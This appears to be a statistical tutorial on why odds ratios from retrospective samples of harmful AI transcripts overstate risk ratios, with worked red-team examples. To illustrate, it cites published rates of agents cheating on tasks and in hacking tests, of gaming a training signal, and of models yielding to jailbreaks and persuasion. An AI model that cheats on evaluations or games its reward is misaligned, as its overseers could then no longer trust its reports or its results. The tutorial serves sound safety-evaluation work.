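# Reading odds ratios as risk ratios in retrospective samples of harmful AI outputs

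## Risk, odds and retrospective samples of transcripts

An odds ratio measures how strongly two yes-or-no features, such as smoking and lung cancer, go together. Epidemiologists have used it since the 1950s because they can compute it even when they sample sick and healthy people separately and then ask who smoked. Researchers who study AI failures now often collect data in the same way, by gathering conversations in which a language model produced something harmful and others in which it did not, and comparing the two.

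Suppose the comparison yields an odds ratio of 6 for prompts with a role-play framing. This means that the odds of a harmful output are six times as high with role play. It doesn't mean that a harmful output is six times as likely, because "times as likely" compares risks, and the odds ratio can be 6 when the risk has only tripled.

### Risk and odds in a two-by-two table

Here, a harmful output is a model response that meets a stated definition of harm. The exposure, a term from epidemiology, is the feature whose link with harm an analyst wants to study, such as a framing, a language or a model version. Each transcript either has the exposure or doesn't, and either contains a harmful output or doesn't, so it falls into one of four cells.

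In this invented example, a red team (testers who try to make a model misbehave) has run 10,000 conversations, half of which put the request inside a role-play framing. A harmful output appears in 60% of the framed conversations and 20% of the unframed ones.

| | Harmful | Not harmful | Total | Risk | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framed | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 | 60% | 1.5 |
| Unframed | 1,000 | 4,000 | 5,000 | 20% | 0.25 |
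| All | 4,000 | 6,000 | 10,000 | 40% | 0.67 |

The risk in a group is the share of its transcripts that are harmful. Red teams usually report it as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attack attempts that a judge decides produced harmful output. The odds are the number of harmful transcripts divided by the number of harmless ones, which equals the risk divided by one minus the risk. The unframed conversations have one harmful transcript for every four harmless ones, so the odds are 0.25.

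The risk ratio (RR), also called relative risk, is the risk in the exposed group divided by the risk in the unexposed group, here 60% / 20% = 3. The odds ratio (OR) is the same ratio calculated with odds, here 1.5 / 0.25 = 6. Both ratios are correct, but only the RR measures how many times as likely a harmful output is with the framing. The inflation factor is the OR divided by the RR, which is 2 here.

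The baseline risk is the risk in the unexposed group, 20%. The outcome prevalence is the share of all transcripts in the table that are harmful, 40%, and the exposure prevalence is the share that are exposed, 50%.

Odds ratios already appear in evaluations of language models. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), which studies whether models act differently in Indic languages when the prompt hints at a test, gives its results as odds ratios of refusal. For harmful prompts in English, these range from 1.18 to 2.17, depending on the hint. Few people find odds ratios easy to read. King and Zeng (2002), in *Estimating risk and rate levels, ratios and differences in case-control studies*, reported that they had found no author who claimed to be more comfortable using an odds ratio with the general public.

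Teaching material can also misstate odds ratios. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* (Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues, 2021), a tutorial, uses a Spanish study of lung cancer in people who had never smoked. In that study, 39.3% of the patients and 26.0% of the people without cancer had high levels of radon, a radioactive gas, in their homes. The odds ratio is 1.84, and the tutorial says patients were 1.84 times "more likely" to have a history of high exposure. The ratio of the two percentages shows that they were 1.51 times as likely.

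### Why analysts sample by outcome

Anyone with the full table can calculate the RR directly. Filling in the table is hard because it requires labelling every transcript, and harmful ones are very rare in ordinary use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations and counted misbehaviour per 100,000. In GPT-5.4's traffic, they found "calculator hacking", their label for one way of gaming the training signal, at a rate of 35.2 per 100,000. At that rate, someone reading conversations at random would have to read about 1.1 million to find 400 examples.

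An audit of a mental-health chatbot shows the same arithmetic on a smaller scale. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) used a language model to flag conversations that might involve suicide or self-injury. It flagged 800 of 20,000 real conversations. The product's own safety classifier had already caught 456 of these. Clinicians read the other 344 and found three in which a user disclosed self-injury and received no crisis resources. Clinicians also read 600 conversations drawn at random, nearly twice as many, and found no failures. Six of the 600 touched on suicide or self-injury, and the chatbot had handled all six properly.

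Automated detectors reduce the work of a first pass, but someone still has to check what they flag. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) describes several detectors for signs of psychological harm, which flagged between 0.4% and 3.8% of responses in a sample from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older OpenAI models. To estimate how often the flags were correct, the researchers read a stratified sample of 100 flagged items and weighted the results to correct for the stratification. *CARE* (2026), which describes a system for reviewing customer-service conversations, states that deep review takes substantial resources and that the choice of cases to review affects what anyone can conclude.

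Generating new outputs instead of reading old ones does not remove the problem. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), researchers put 313 harmful requests to several models and drew 10,000 responses to each. The number of requests with at least one harmful response rose by a factor of 6 to 60. So for many requests the chance of a harmful response is low but not zero, and finding one by brute-force sampling takes a large number of responses.

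Harmful outputs are easier to find with test prompts. When Stamatis's team ran a published set of prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drug use, the six general-purpose models gave harmful replies between 18% and 52% of the time. Careful labelling still takes time, so an analyst may well prefer to study a few hundred transcripts closely rather than ten thousand badly.

To save effort, analysts usually sample transcripts by outcome. They take some because they contain a harmful output (the cases) and others for comparison (the controls), then look up the exposure in both. The controls show how common the exposure is in the base population, meaning all the transcripts from which the cases came. This is called a retrospective, or case-control, sample. Cole, introducing a 1980 monograph on the method, traces its use in cancer research to Janet Lane-Claypon's 1926 study of breast cancer,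 and treats Richard Doll and Austin Bradford Hill's work on smoking and lung cancer as the model for what followed. The method still appeals for the reason Cornfield gave in 1956 in *A Statistical Problem Arising from Retrospective Studies*. Few people get any one disease in a given year, and a retrospective study spares researchers from observing large numbers who never fall ill.

### What the sample keeps and what it loses

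Return to the red team. The analyst draws 400 cases at random from the 4,000 harmful transcripts, which is 10% of them, and 300 controls from the 6,000 non-harmful ones, which is 5%. If chance plays no tricks, the sample looks like this:

| | Cases | Controls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framed | 300 | 100 | 400 |
| Unframed | 100 | 200 | 300 |
| Total | 400 | 300 | 700 |

This table has the same layout as the earlier one, but its row percentages don't estimate risks because the transcripts were sampled by outcome. Of the 400 framed transcripts in the sample, 300 (75%) are harmful, compared with 100 of the 300 unframed ones (33%). Dividing these percentages gives 2.25, which is not a valid estimate of the risk ratio.

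That number means nothing. The analyst decided how many controls to draw, and the row shares depend on that decision. Monaghan and colleagues make the general point that investigators set the ratio of cases to controls, so the share of cases in the sample does not reflect the risk in the population. Keeping the same 400 cases and changing only the number of controls gives:

| Controls drawn | Harmful share, framed | Harmful share, unframed | Ratio of shares | Exposure odds ratio |
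|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 93.8% | 71.4% | 1.31 | 6 |
| 300 | 75.0% | 33.3% | 2.25 | 6 |
| 600 | 60.0% | 20.0% | 3.00 | 6 |
| 3,000 | 23.1% | 4.8% | 4.85 | 6 |

The ratio of shares rises from near 1 towards 6 as the number of controls increases. With 600 controls it happens to be right, because the sample then includes 10% of the non-harmful transcripts, the same fraction as for the cases, and so has the same proportions as the population. An analyst who does not know the two fractions cannot tell when this has happened.

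The exposure odds ratio, in the last column, does not change. It is calculated down the columns instead of along the rows. Among the cases, 300 are framed and 100 are not, so the odds of exposure are 3. Among the 300 controls, 100 are framed and 200 are not, so the odds are 0.5. Dividing 3 by 0.5 gives 6, the same OR as in the full population.

In *Authors' Reply*, Rosendaal and Reitsma (2006) gave the same demonstration while defending a study of bleeding in patients on blood thinners. They imagined 10,000 people, a fifth of whom carry a genetic trait that raises the risk of bleeding from 1% to 2.5%. The OR is 2.54 whether the calculation includes everyone or uses only one in ten, or one in a hundred, of the healthy people as controls. But with only a sample of the healthy people, one can no longer work out the risks.

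### Why the odds ratio survives

The proof takes a few lines of Bayes' theorem, the rule that turns the probability of harm given exposure into the probability of exposure given harm. Write H for harmful, N for not harmful, E for exposed and U for unexposed. By the theorem,

P(E|H) = P(H|E) × P(E) / P(H)

P(U|H) = P(H|U) × P(U) / P(H)

Dividing the first by the second removes P(H) and leaves the odds of exposure among harmful transcripts:

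P(E|H) / P(U|H) = [P(H|E) / P(H|U)] × [P(E) / P(U)]

The same steps for the non-harmful transcripts give

P(E|N) / P(U|N) = [P(N|E) / P(N|U)] × [P(E) / P(U)]

Now divide the harmful line by the non-harmful one. The factor P(E)/P(U), which records how common the exposure is, appears in both and cancels. On the left is the exposure odds ratio. On the right, after rearranging, is

[P(H|E) / P(N|E)] / [P(H|U) / P(N|U)]

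which is the odds of harm with the exposure over the odds of harm without it. That is the OR.

In the red-team example, half the conversations are framed, so P(E)/P(U) is 1. The harmful line gives exposure odds of 3 × 1 = 3, where the first 3 is the RR. The non-harmful line gives 0.4/0.8 × 1 = 0.5. Dividing 3 by 0.5 gives an odds ratio of 6, which is double the RR because the controls are all non-harmful transcripts. Controls drawn from the whole base population, harmful transcripts included, would have had exposure odds of 1, and the ratio would have equalled the RR.

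Sampling does no damage because it multiplies each column of the table by a constant. The sample holds 10% of both harmful cells and 5% of both non-harmful cells, so the calculation is

(10% × 3,000) × (5% × 4,000) / [(10% × 1,000) × (5% × 2,000)]

Each percentage cancels out of the odds ratio because it appears once in the numerator and once in the denominator. The percentages don't cancel out of a row share such as the framed share, (10% × 3,000) / (10% × 3,000 + 5% × 2,000), because the denominator adds terms with different percentages.

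### Cornfield's approximation

This was not widely known before 1951. Researchers compared how many patients and how many healthy people had smoked, and critics objected that such comparisons gave no information about disease rates, which were what people wanted to know. Breslow, in *Case-Control Studies*, credits Jerome Cornfield, a statistician at the US National Institutes of Health, with correcting the critics. Cornfield's 1951 paper used Bayes' theorem to show that the exposure odds ratio equals the disease odds ratio, which approximates the relative risk when the disease is rare.

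The 1956 paper sets out the algebra in a form that shows exactly where rarity comes in. Let P be the outcome prevalence, p₁ the share of cases with the exposure and p₂ the share of non-cases with it. Then

RR = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] × [(1 − p₁)P + (1 − p₂)(1 − P)] / [p₁P + p₂(1 − P)]

This formula is exact. The fraction on the right is the share of the whole population without the exposure divided by the share with it. If P is tiny, nearly everyone in the population is a non-case, so the terms multiplied by P are negligible and the fraction is approximately (1 − p₂)/p₂, the same ratio among non-cases alone. The analyst can estimate that ratio from the sample without knowing P.

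In the red-team example, p₁ is 0.75, p₂ is one third and P is 0.4. The exact formula gives 3 × 0.5/0.5 = 3. The shortened formula gives 3 × 2 = 6, and the error comes entirely from treating P, which is 40%, as close to zero.

Cornfield had lung cancer in mind, for which the approximation is good. But Cornfield said the rest of the paper would call the approximate quantity "the relative risk", and the usage persisted. Breslow and Day, in the 1980 monograph that Cole introduces, likewise said they would use the approximation "repeatedly and without further comment", on the assumption that its conditions held. By 2002, King and Zeng thought the term "relative risk" was no longer useful, because people used it for rate ratios, risk ratios and odds ratios alike. Readers who see the term in a study of transcripts should check which ratio the author computed.

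### From "an odds ratio of 6" to "six times as likely"

An analyst with a retrospective sample and an odds ratio of 6 can say that harmful outputs are about six times as likely with the exposure as without it if four premises hold. (Whether the exposure causes the difference is a further question.)

1. The analyst selected cases and controls without regard to exposure. The cancelling in the proof needs one sampling fraction for all the harmful transcripts and one for all the non-harmful ones. Breslow and Day give an example in which the true OR is 2.03. If researchers draw 10% of the exposed healthy people as controls but only 5% of the unexposed, the OR falls to 1.02 and the effect seems to vanish. The error can go the other way. Suppose a search for harmful transcripts catches 10% of the framed ones and 5% of the unframed, perhaps because role-play wording helps to trigger it. The red-team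 analyst would then have 300 framed cases and 50 unframed, and an odds ratio of 12.

2. The controls represent the non-harmful transcripts of a stated population. *Study Design in Clinical and Epidemiologic Research* gives the test that epidemiologists apply: a control must be someone who would have counted as a case had the event happened to them. Breslow suggests planning the ideal full study first and treating the sample as a random draw from it. For transcripts, the full study would label every conversation in some named set of logs. Cases from a red-team exercise and controls from everyday chat do not come from one such set, and an odds ratio between them partly measures how differently testers and ordinary users write.

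3. Risk is small in every exposure group. This is the rare event assumption, which medical writers call the rare disease assumption. In its strict form, as King and Zeng state it, the risk approaches zero in the exposed group and in the unexposed group alike. In practice a risk that is merely very small will do. The red-team data, with risks of 60% and 20%, are nowhere near it.

4. Adjustment for other variables has not altered the reported OR. Analysts often take their odds ratio from a regression model that also accounts for other features, such as the topic of the request, and the adjusted figure can differ from the one in the plain two-by-two table even when those features are equally common in the exposed and unexposed groups. Pearce (2011) has a teaching example with 1,500 exposed and 1,500 unexposed people in each of two age groups. The OR is 4.47 among the young and 4.49 among the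 old. Put the two groups together and it is 3.29.

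## When the odds ratio stops approximating the risk ratio

In the red-team example, the odds ratio is twice the risk ratio. The gap between the two ratios depends only on the risks with and without the role-play framing.

### The inflation factor

Write p₁ for the risk in the exposed group and p₀ for the baseline risk. Replacing each odds with the risk over one minus the risk gives

OR = [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] = (p₁ / p₀) × (1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁)

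The fraction p₁/p₀ is the RR, so the inflation factor is

OR / RR = (1 − p₀) / (1 − p₁)

For the red team this is 0.8 / 0.4 = 2.

The right-hand side compares the harmless shares of the two groups. Role play raises the harmful share from 20% to 60%, so the RR is 3. It also lowers the harmless share from 80% to 40%, a ratio of 80/40 = 2. The OR is the product of these two ratios, 3 × 2 = 6. When harmful outputs are rare in both groups, nearly all outputs are harmless, so the ratio of harmless shares is close to 1 and the OR is close to the RR.

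The OR therefore treats the two outcomes alike. An analyst who studied harmless outputs instead would get an OR of 1/6, which carries the same information as 6. Cummings, in *The Relative Merits of Risk Ratios and Odds Ratios*, counts this symmetry as a convenience of the OR. The RR is not symmetric. The framing multiplies the risk of a harmful output by 3 and the chance of a harmless one by 1/2, and an analyst can't calculate either number from the other without knowing the baseline risk.

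The RR and the inflation factor are both above 1 when p₁ is greater than p₀, and both below 1 when p₁ is smaller. Since the OR is the RR multiplied by this factor, it is further from 1 than the RR in both cases, as *A simple method for estimating relative risk using logistic regression* (Diaz-Quijano, 2012) also points out. Reading an OR as an RR therefore exaggerates any effect but never gets its direction wrong.

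The exaggeration grows slowly at first and then very fast. Here the RR stays at 3 while the baseline risk rises:

| Baseline risk | Exposed risk | RR | OR | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 3 | 3.01 | 1.002 |
| 1% | 3% | 3 | 3.06 | 1.02 |
| 5% | 15% | 3 | 3.35 | 1.12 |
| 10% | 30% | 3 | 3.86 | 1.29 |
| 20% | 60% | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| 30% | 90% | 3 | 21 | 7 |

In the last row, the RR is close to its maximum. A risk cannot exceed 100%, so with a baseline risk of 30% the RR cannot exceed 3.33. The OR, however, goes to infinity as the risk in the exposed group approaches 100%.

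Diaz-Quijano's artificial data set of 1,000 people shows the same pattern. When the share of people with the outcome rose from 20% to 50%, the RR for one risk factor barely changed, from 3.88 to 3.90, but its OR rose from 5.22 to 15.23.

### How rare is rare enough

When the RR is above 1, the inflation factor is at most 1/(1 − p₁), because 1 − p₀ cannot exceed 1. This bound depends only on the exposed risk, p₁. If 60% of framed conversations are harmful, the OR is at most 2.5 times the RR.

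With a guess at the RR, an analyst can also work out how low the baseline must be. Let k be the largest inflation factor the analyst will accept. Substituting RR × p₀ for p₁ and solving for p₀ gives

p₀ = (k − 1) / (k × RR − 1)

Setting k to 1.1 gives the baseline risk below which the OR exceeds the RR by less than 10%. If the RR is 2, that baseline is 0.1 / 1.2, or 8.3%. The table also gives the baseline at which the OR is double the RR.

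| RR | Baseline risk at 10% inflation | Exposed risk at that point | Baseline risk at which OR is double RR | Exposed risk at that point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15.4% | 23.1% | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 16.7% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 3 | 4.3% | 13.0% | 20% | 60% |
| 5 | 2.2% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 55.6% |
| 20 | 0.48% | 9.5% | 2.6% | 51.3% |

As the RR rises, the highest baseline risk that keeps inflation under 10% falls steeply, while the highest exposed risk that does so levels off just above 9%. However large the RR, an exposed risk below 9.1% keeps inflation under 10%, and an exposed risk below 50% keeps the OR below twice the RR.

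Most writers offer a single cut-off instead, but they disagree about the number and about which risk it applies to. *What Do Case-Control Studies Estimate?* (Knol, Vandenbroucke and colleagues, 2008) traces 10% to a 1982 paper by Greenland and Thomas and cites other authors for 5% and 20%. The 10% there is a cumulative incidence, the share of people who develop the disease during the study period. *Overestimation of Relative Risk and Prevalence Ratio* (Gnardellis, Notara and colleagues, 2022) applies 10% to the incidence in the studied population, which for transcripts would be the outcome prevalence. Another common version applies it to the unexposed group alone. Cummings gives no number but sets a stricter condition, that the outcome be rare in every stratum, or subgroup, of the analysis.

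Which risk the cut-off applies to matters more than whether it is 5% or 10%. A cut-off of 5% on the risk in the higher-risk group limits inflation to 5.3%, one of 10% limits it to 11.1%, and one of 20% limits it to 25%. The same cut-offs barely limit inflation when they apply to the baseline risk. With a baseline risk of 10%, inflation is 12.5% if the RR is 2 and 80% if the RR is 5. If the RR is 9, the exposed risk is 90% and the OR is 81. A cut-off on outcome prevalence is somewhat stricter because exposed transcripts count towards it, but a sample can still meet it despite a very high exposed risk if few transcripts are exposed.

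The approximation is usually safe for everyday traffic. If the baseline risk were the 35.2 per 100,000 that Williams and colleagues found for calculator hacking, an exposure would have to multiply the risk by about 260 before the odds ratio overstated the risk ratio by 10%. In the prompt tests by Stamatis and colleagues, the lowest rate was 18%, and with that baseline the overstatement passes 10% once the risk ratio passes 1.41. With their highest rate, 52%, it does so at 1.08, so almost any effect worth reporting would be overstated by more than 10%.

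Epidemiologists do not often check whether the OR approximates the risk ratio. Knol and colleagues read 150 published case-control studies and judged that 16 needed the rare disease assumption to interpret the OR as a risk ratio. None of those 16 discussed the assumption, and the four studies that did discuss it didn't need it. Whether a study needs the assumption depends partly on how the researchers choose controls.

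### Rates from published evaluations

In published evaluations of AI models, some rates of harmful output are low enough that the two ratios are interchangeable, while others are high enough that the ratios differ greatly. These evaluations report risks directly, so readers can calculate both ratios and see what odds ratio a retrospective sample of the same outputs would have given.

In December 2026, the AI security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests. One benchmark measures how often an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task, averaged over 25 scenarios. When models are compared on this benchmark, the exposure is the model. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports Gray Swan's figures for other models, including 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable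 5.2, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Gray Swan also publishes jailbreak rates per attempt. On its test of safeguards against chemical misuse, the rates were 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Gemini 4 Neon. In a public red-teaming contest in November 2026, the rates ranged from 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) used an automated monitor to look for cheating in its own evaluations. It treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some instances. According to a Chinese news report by 茄子 (2026), *最新安全评估报告*, GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%) in the institute's tests of hacking ability, and Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat in 7.8%.

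Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) found much higher rates in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They asked three models for help making regulated drugs in 126,000 conversations. Half of the conversations used one of seven principles of persuasion, and the other half used matched prompts without it. The models complied in 51.3% of conversations with persuasion and 35.3% of those without. The rates were 83% and 47% for the commitment principle, and 45% and 23% for unity. An earlier study of an older model, GPT-4o mini, found rates of 72.1% and 33.4%.

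| Comparison | Lower risk | Higher risk | RR | OR | Inflation factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating: Claude Fable 5.2 against GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 4.1% | 5.1 | 5.3 | 1.03 |
| Chemical jailbreaks: Gemini 4 Neon against GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 5.7% | 4.1 | 4.3 | 1.05 |
| Cheating in hacking tests: GPT-5.4 against Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% | 14.1% | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.07 |
| Jailbreak contest: easiest model against hardest | 0.3% | 11.4% | 38 | 43 | 1.13 |
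| Cheating: Gemini 3.8 Flash against Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | 62.8% | 1.23 | 1.63 | 1.32 |
| Persuasion: all seven principles | 35.3% | 51.3% | 1.45 | 1.93 | 1.33 |
| Persuasion: unity | 23% | 45% | 1.96 | 2.74 | 1.40 |
| Persuasion: GPT-4o mini | 33.4% | 72.1% | 2.2 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Cheating: Gemini 3.8 Flash against GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | 62.8% | 79 | 209 | 2.7 |
| Persuasion: commitment | 47% | 83% | 1.8 | 5.5 | 3.1 |

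GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% risk is the baseline for two of the cheating comparisons. It would pass any of the usual rules for a rare outcome, yet the odds ratio is 1.03 times the risk ratio in one comparison and 2.7 times in the other. The difference comes entirely from the higher of the two risks in each comparison. A 10% rule for the exposed group would be too strict for the hacking tests, where that group's risk is 14.1% but the odds ratio is only 7% higher than the risk ratio.

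At the top of the table, chance matters far more than the gap between the RR of 5.1 and the OR of 5.3. Faisal gives a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, which has the same 4.1% cheating rate as Claude Fable 5.2. With that interval, the RR could be anywhere from 1.5 to about 10, even if GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% were exact.

The definition of harm also affects the OR, sometimes without affecting the RR. Meincke and colleagues coded each response as no compliance, partial compliance or full compliance, but their online summary gives a single compliance rate per condition without stating how partial compliance counts towards it. Suppose, for illustration, that the rates for commitment include partial compliance and that half of the complying responses in each condition were full. Counting only full compliance as harmful would give risks of 23.5% and 41.5%. The RR would still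 be 1.77, but the OR would fall from 5.5 to 2.3, even though no response had been coded differently.

### What a confidence interval covers

An analyst might hope that the uncertainty around an OR is wide enough to take in the RR. For the red-team sample it isn't. Statisticians calculate the interval on the logarithm of the OR, whose standard error is the square root of the sum of one over each of the sample's four cells:

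√(1/300 + 1/100 + 1/100 + 1/200) = 0.168

The natural logarithm of 6 is 1.792. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives 1.462 and 2.122. Converting back gives a 95% interval of about 4.3 to 8.3, which is well above the true RR of 3.

The interval is valid for the OR. It describes how much the estimate would vary if the analyst drew the sample again, and every such sample estimates the population's OR, which is 6. A larger sample therefore narrows the interval around 6 and moves its lower end further from the risk ratio of 3. If the analyst took all 4,000 harmful transcripts as cases and 3,000 of the others as controls, the interval would run from 5.4 to 6.7. With only 40 cases and 30 controls in the same proportions, it would run from 2.1 to 17, which includes 3 only because so small a sample can rule out very little.

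The same thing happens with real patients, as in a study of 132 women with breast cancer that Gnardellis and colleagues reanalysed. Within five years, 26 of the 34 women with a mixed type of tumour had died, compared with 38 of the 98 with the ordinary ductal type. The risks are 76% and 39%, so the RR is 1.97, but the OR is 5.13. Although the study is small and the interval for the OR is wide (2.11 to 12.50), the interval excludes the RR.

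### The cardiac referral study

The best-known case of this misreading followed a 1999 experiment by Schulman and colleagues, in which 720 doctors watched recorded interviews with actors playing patients with chest pain. The doctors then decided whether to refer the patients for cardiac catheterization, a test that examines the arteries of the heart. The OR for referral was 0.6 both for black patients compared with white patients and for women compared with men. News reports said that black people and women were 40% less likely to be referred.

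Schwartz, Woloshin and Welch corrected this later that year in *Misunderstandings about the Effects of Race and Sex on Physicians' Referrals for Cardiac Catheterization*. Doctors had referred 84.7% of black patients and 90.6% of white patients. The rates were also 84.7% for women and 90.6% for men. The risk ratio was 0.93, so black patients were 7% less likely than white patients to be referred. Doctors referred the large majority of patients, so the outcome was far from rare.

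The larger number has some merit, though, for a reader who cares about the patients whom doctors failed to refer. That reader would compare 15.3% with 9.4% and find that black patients were 1.63 times as likely not to be referred. The OR for non-referral is 1.74, which is much closer to the risk ratio because non-referral is less common than referral. The reporters' mistake was to describe an odds ratio for referral with the words "less likely".

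Careful wording may not stop readers from mistaking an odds ratio for a risk ratio. *Relative Measures of Association for Binary Outcomes* gives an example in which people who received a subsidy for malaria tests were 1.45 times as likely to get tested, with an odds ratio of 2.7. It notes that even when researchers write "2.7 times the odds", journalists and other readers naturally take this to mean 2.7 times as likely. Researchers make the mistake too. A reader's reply in the *BMJ*, citing a 2001 survey of two medical journals by Holcomb and colleagues, reports that 26% of the articles that used an odds ratio interpreted it as a risk ratio.

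### How often the difference changes a conclusion

In *When can odds ratios mislead?*, Davies, Crombie and Tavakoli (1998) argued that the OR and the RR differ greatly only when the effect is large and the initial risk is high. Mistaking one for the other then makes a large effect look even larger, which they thought seldom changes a qualitative judgement. For increases in risk, they noted that the OR is no more than twice the RR as long as the OR times the initial risk is below 100%.

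The limit follows from the inflation formula, which one can rewrite as

OR / RR = 1 + p₀ × (OR − 1)

If p₀ × OR is below 1, the right-hand side is below 2. p₀ × OR is also the exposed risk that a reader would calculate after mistaking the OR for an RR. It would be 6 × 20% = 120% in the red-team example and 5.5 × 47% = 259% for commitment, both of which are impossible. Anyone who knows the baseline can catch the worst misreadings this way, but an analyst with only a retrospective sample doesn't know the baseline and so can't make this check.

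Much of the table of published rates supports Davies and colleagues. In every row, the OR is in the same direction as the risk ratio, as it must be. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheats far more often than GPT-6.2 Astra whether we use the risk ratio of 79 or the OR of 209, and no sensible choice between the two models depends on the difference. The OR is enough to judge whether an exposure matters at all.

The argument is much weaker for the commitment technique. Someone who reads its odds ratio of 5.5 as a risk ratio will conclude that it makes compliance more than five times as likely, when the actual increase is less than twofold. An effect of 36 percentage points is large, but a safety team usually wants to know more than that. It may need to predict how many harmful outputs a change will cause, or to decide which of several problems to fix first.

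For the second purpose, the OR can put the problems in the wrong order. Unity has a larger RR than commitment (1.96 against 1.77) but a much smaller OR (2.7 against 5.5). Social proof, with compliance of 76% against 57%, ranks fifth of the seven principles by RR but third by OR. A high baseline moves a principle up the OR ranking even when its RR is modest. Meincke and colleagues caution against reading their results as a general ranking of the principles, since the size of each effect depends on how they worded the prompts. The reversal, however, follows from the arithmetic and can arise with any exposures whose baselines differ this much.

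(Neither ranking is simply the right one. Commitment adds 36 percentage points and unity 22, so a team that wants to prevent the largest number of harmful outputs might well start with commitment. It should do so because of the 36 points, which a retrospective sample cannot supply on its own.)

The OR can also exaggerate reductions in risk. Davies and colleagues showed that the OR never understates the RR by a larger percentage than the initial risk. This limit is reassuring when the initial risk is 5%, but not when it is 90%. Deeks (1998) replied in a letter also titled *When can odds ratios mislead?*. He accepted their analysis of increases but objected that most treatments are meant to reduce risk, and that doctors usually describe the benefit as a percentage reduction. In his example, a trial of a programme to help mothers breastfeed for longer, 63% of the mothers in the programme had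 stopped by three months, compared with 91% of the others. The risk fell by 31% and the odds by 84%. In a review of seven trials of antimicrobial treatment for women whose waters had broken early, the odds of delivery within seven days fell by 49% and the risk by only 19%.

Reading an odds ratio as a risk ratio can overstate the benefit of a language model safeguard, as it can for Deeks's treatments. Suppose the red team's developer eliminates the effect of role play, so that the harmful share of framed conversations falls from 60% to 20%. The risk falls by 67% and the odds by 83%. A manager who reads the 83% fall as a cut in risk will expect about 10% of framed conversations to remain harmful, half the true share.

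Gaps of this size occur in practice, though not very often. *Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* (Knol, Duijnhoven and colleagues, 2011) examined clinical trials published in five leading medical journals in 2008. Of the 193 trials with a yes-or-no main outcome, 24 reported an odds ratio for it, and in five of those the OR differed from the RR by more than 100%. Because these were trials, the researchers knew the risk in each group and could have reported the RR instead.

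## How common the exposure is

Even if fewer than 1% of a product's conversations contain a harmful output, an analyst can't tell from that overall rate whether an odds ratio can be read as a risk ratio. The inflation factor depends on the risk in each exposure group, while the overall rate is an average of those risks weighted by group size. When few conversations have the exposure, their risk can be very high without raising the overall rate much.

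### A rare exposure with a high risk

Write e for the exposure prevalence. The outcome prevalence, P, is

P = e × p₁ + (1 − e) × p₀

The red team used the role-play framing in half its conversations, so its outcome prevalence of 40% is midway between the two groups' rates of 60% and 20%. In ordinary traffic, the two groups are rarely so close in size. For example, in an invented deployment log of 1,000,000 conversations, users paste a jailbreak template (a ready-made prompt meant to get around the model's safety training) into 1% of them. Of those conversations, 60% are harmful, compared with 0.05% of the rest.

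| | Harmful | Not harmful | Total | Risk | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | 6,000 | 4,000 | 10,000 | 60% | 1.5 |
| No template | 495 | 989,505 | 990,000 | 0.05% | 0.0005 |
| All | 6,495 | 993,505 | 1,000,000 | 0.65% | 0.0065 |

The template conversations add 0.60 percentage points to the overall rate and all the others add 0.05. The total of 0.65% would meet any of the usual cut-offs for a rare outcome, yet the RR is 1,200 and the OR is about 3,000. The inflation factor is 2.5, compared with 2 in the red team's data, even though harmful outputs were about 60 times as common there.

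*Method to estimate relative risk using exposed proportion and case group data* (Yada, 2017) applies the rare event assumption only to the unexposed group, and the log also meets this version of the assumption.

A risk of 60% is realistic for a template that works. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) reports tests of GPT-4o on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. In English, 4% of responses to the plain requests were unsafe, compared with 61% when the testers used one jailbreak method. That gives an RR of 15 and an OR of 37.5. The inflation factor is again about 2.5, but the RR is far below 1,200 because the plain requests in the test were harmful too. In the log, people who don't use the template mostly ask for ordinary things. The RR of 1,200 therefore reflects who uses templates and what they ask for, as well as any effect of the template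 on the model.

OpenAI's traffic also has a low average harassment rate but includes some much riskier prompts. Williams and colleagues found harassment in 63.4 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 responses in ChatGPT. On a set of real prompts that had previously led models to misbehave, the rate was 21.0%. Prompts that risky can make up at most 0.3% of the traffic, since a larger share would push the average above the observed rate. An odds ratio comparing them with the rest would exceed the risk ratio by about 27%. In the system card (a public safety document) for a preview of GPT-5.6, OpenAI warns that error rates on its hard prompts do not represent average production traffic. For the same reason, the average is a poor guide to the risk on hard prompts.

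A retrospective sample from the invented log would also have very few exposed controls. Only 0.4% of the non-harmful conversations use the template, so an analyst who drew 400 controls could expect one or two that use it. About one such sample in five would have none, making the estimated odds ratio infinite. Chance can therefore distort the estimate by more than the inflation factor does.

### King and Zeng's extra condition

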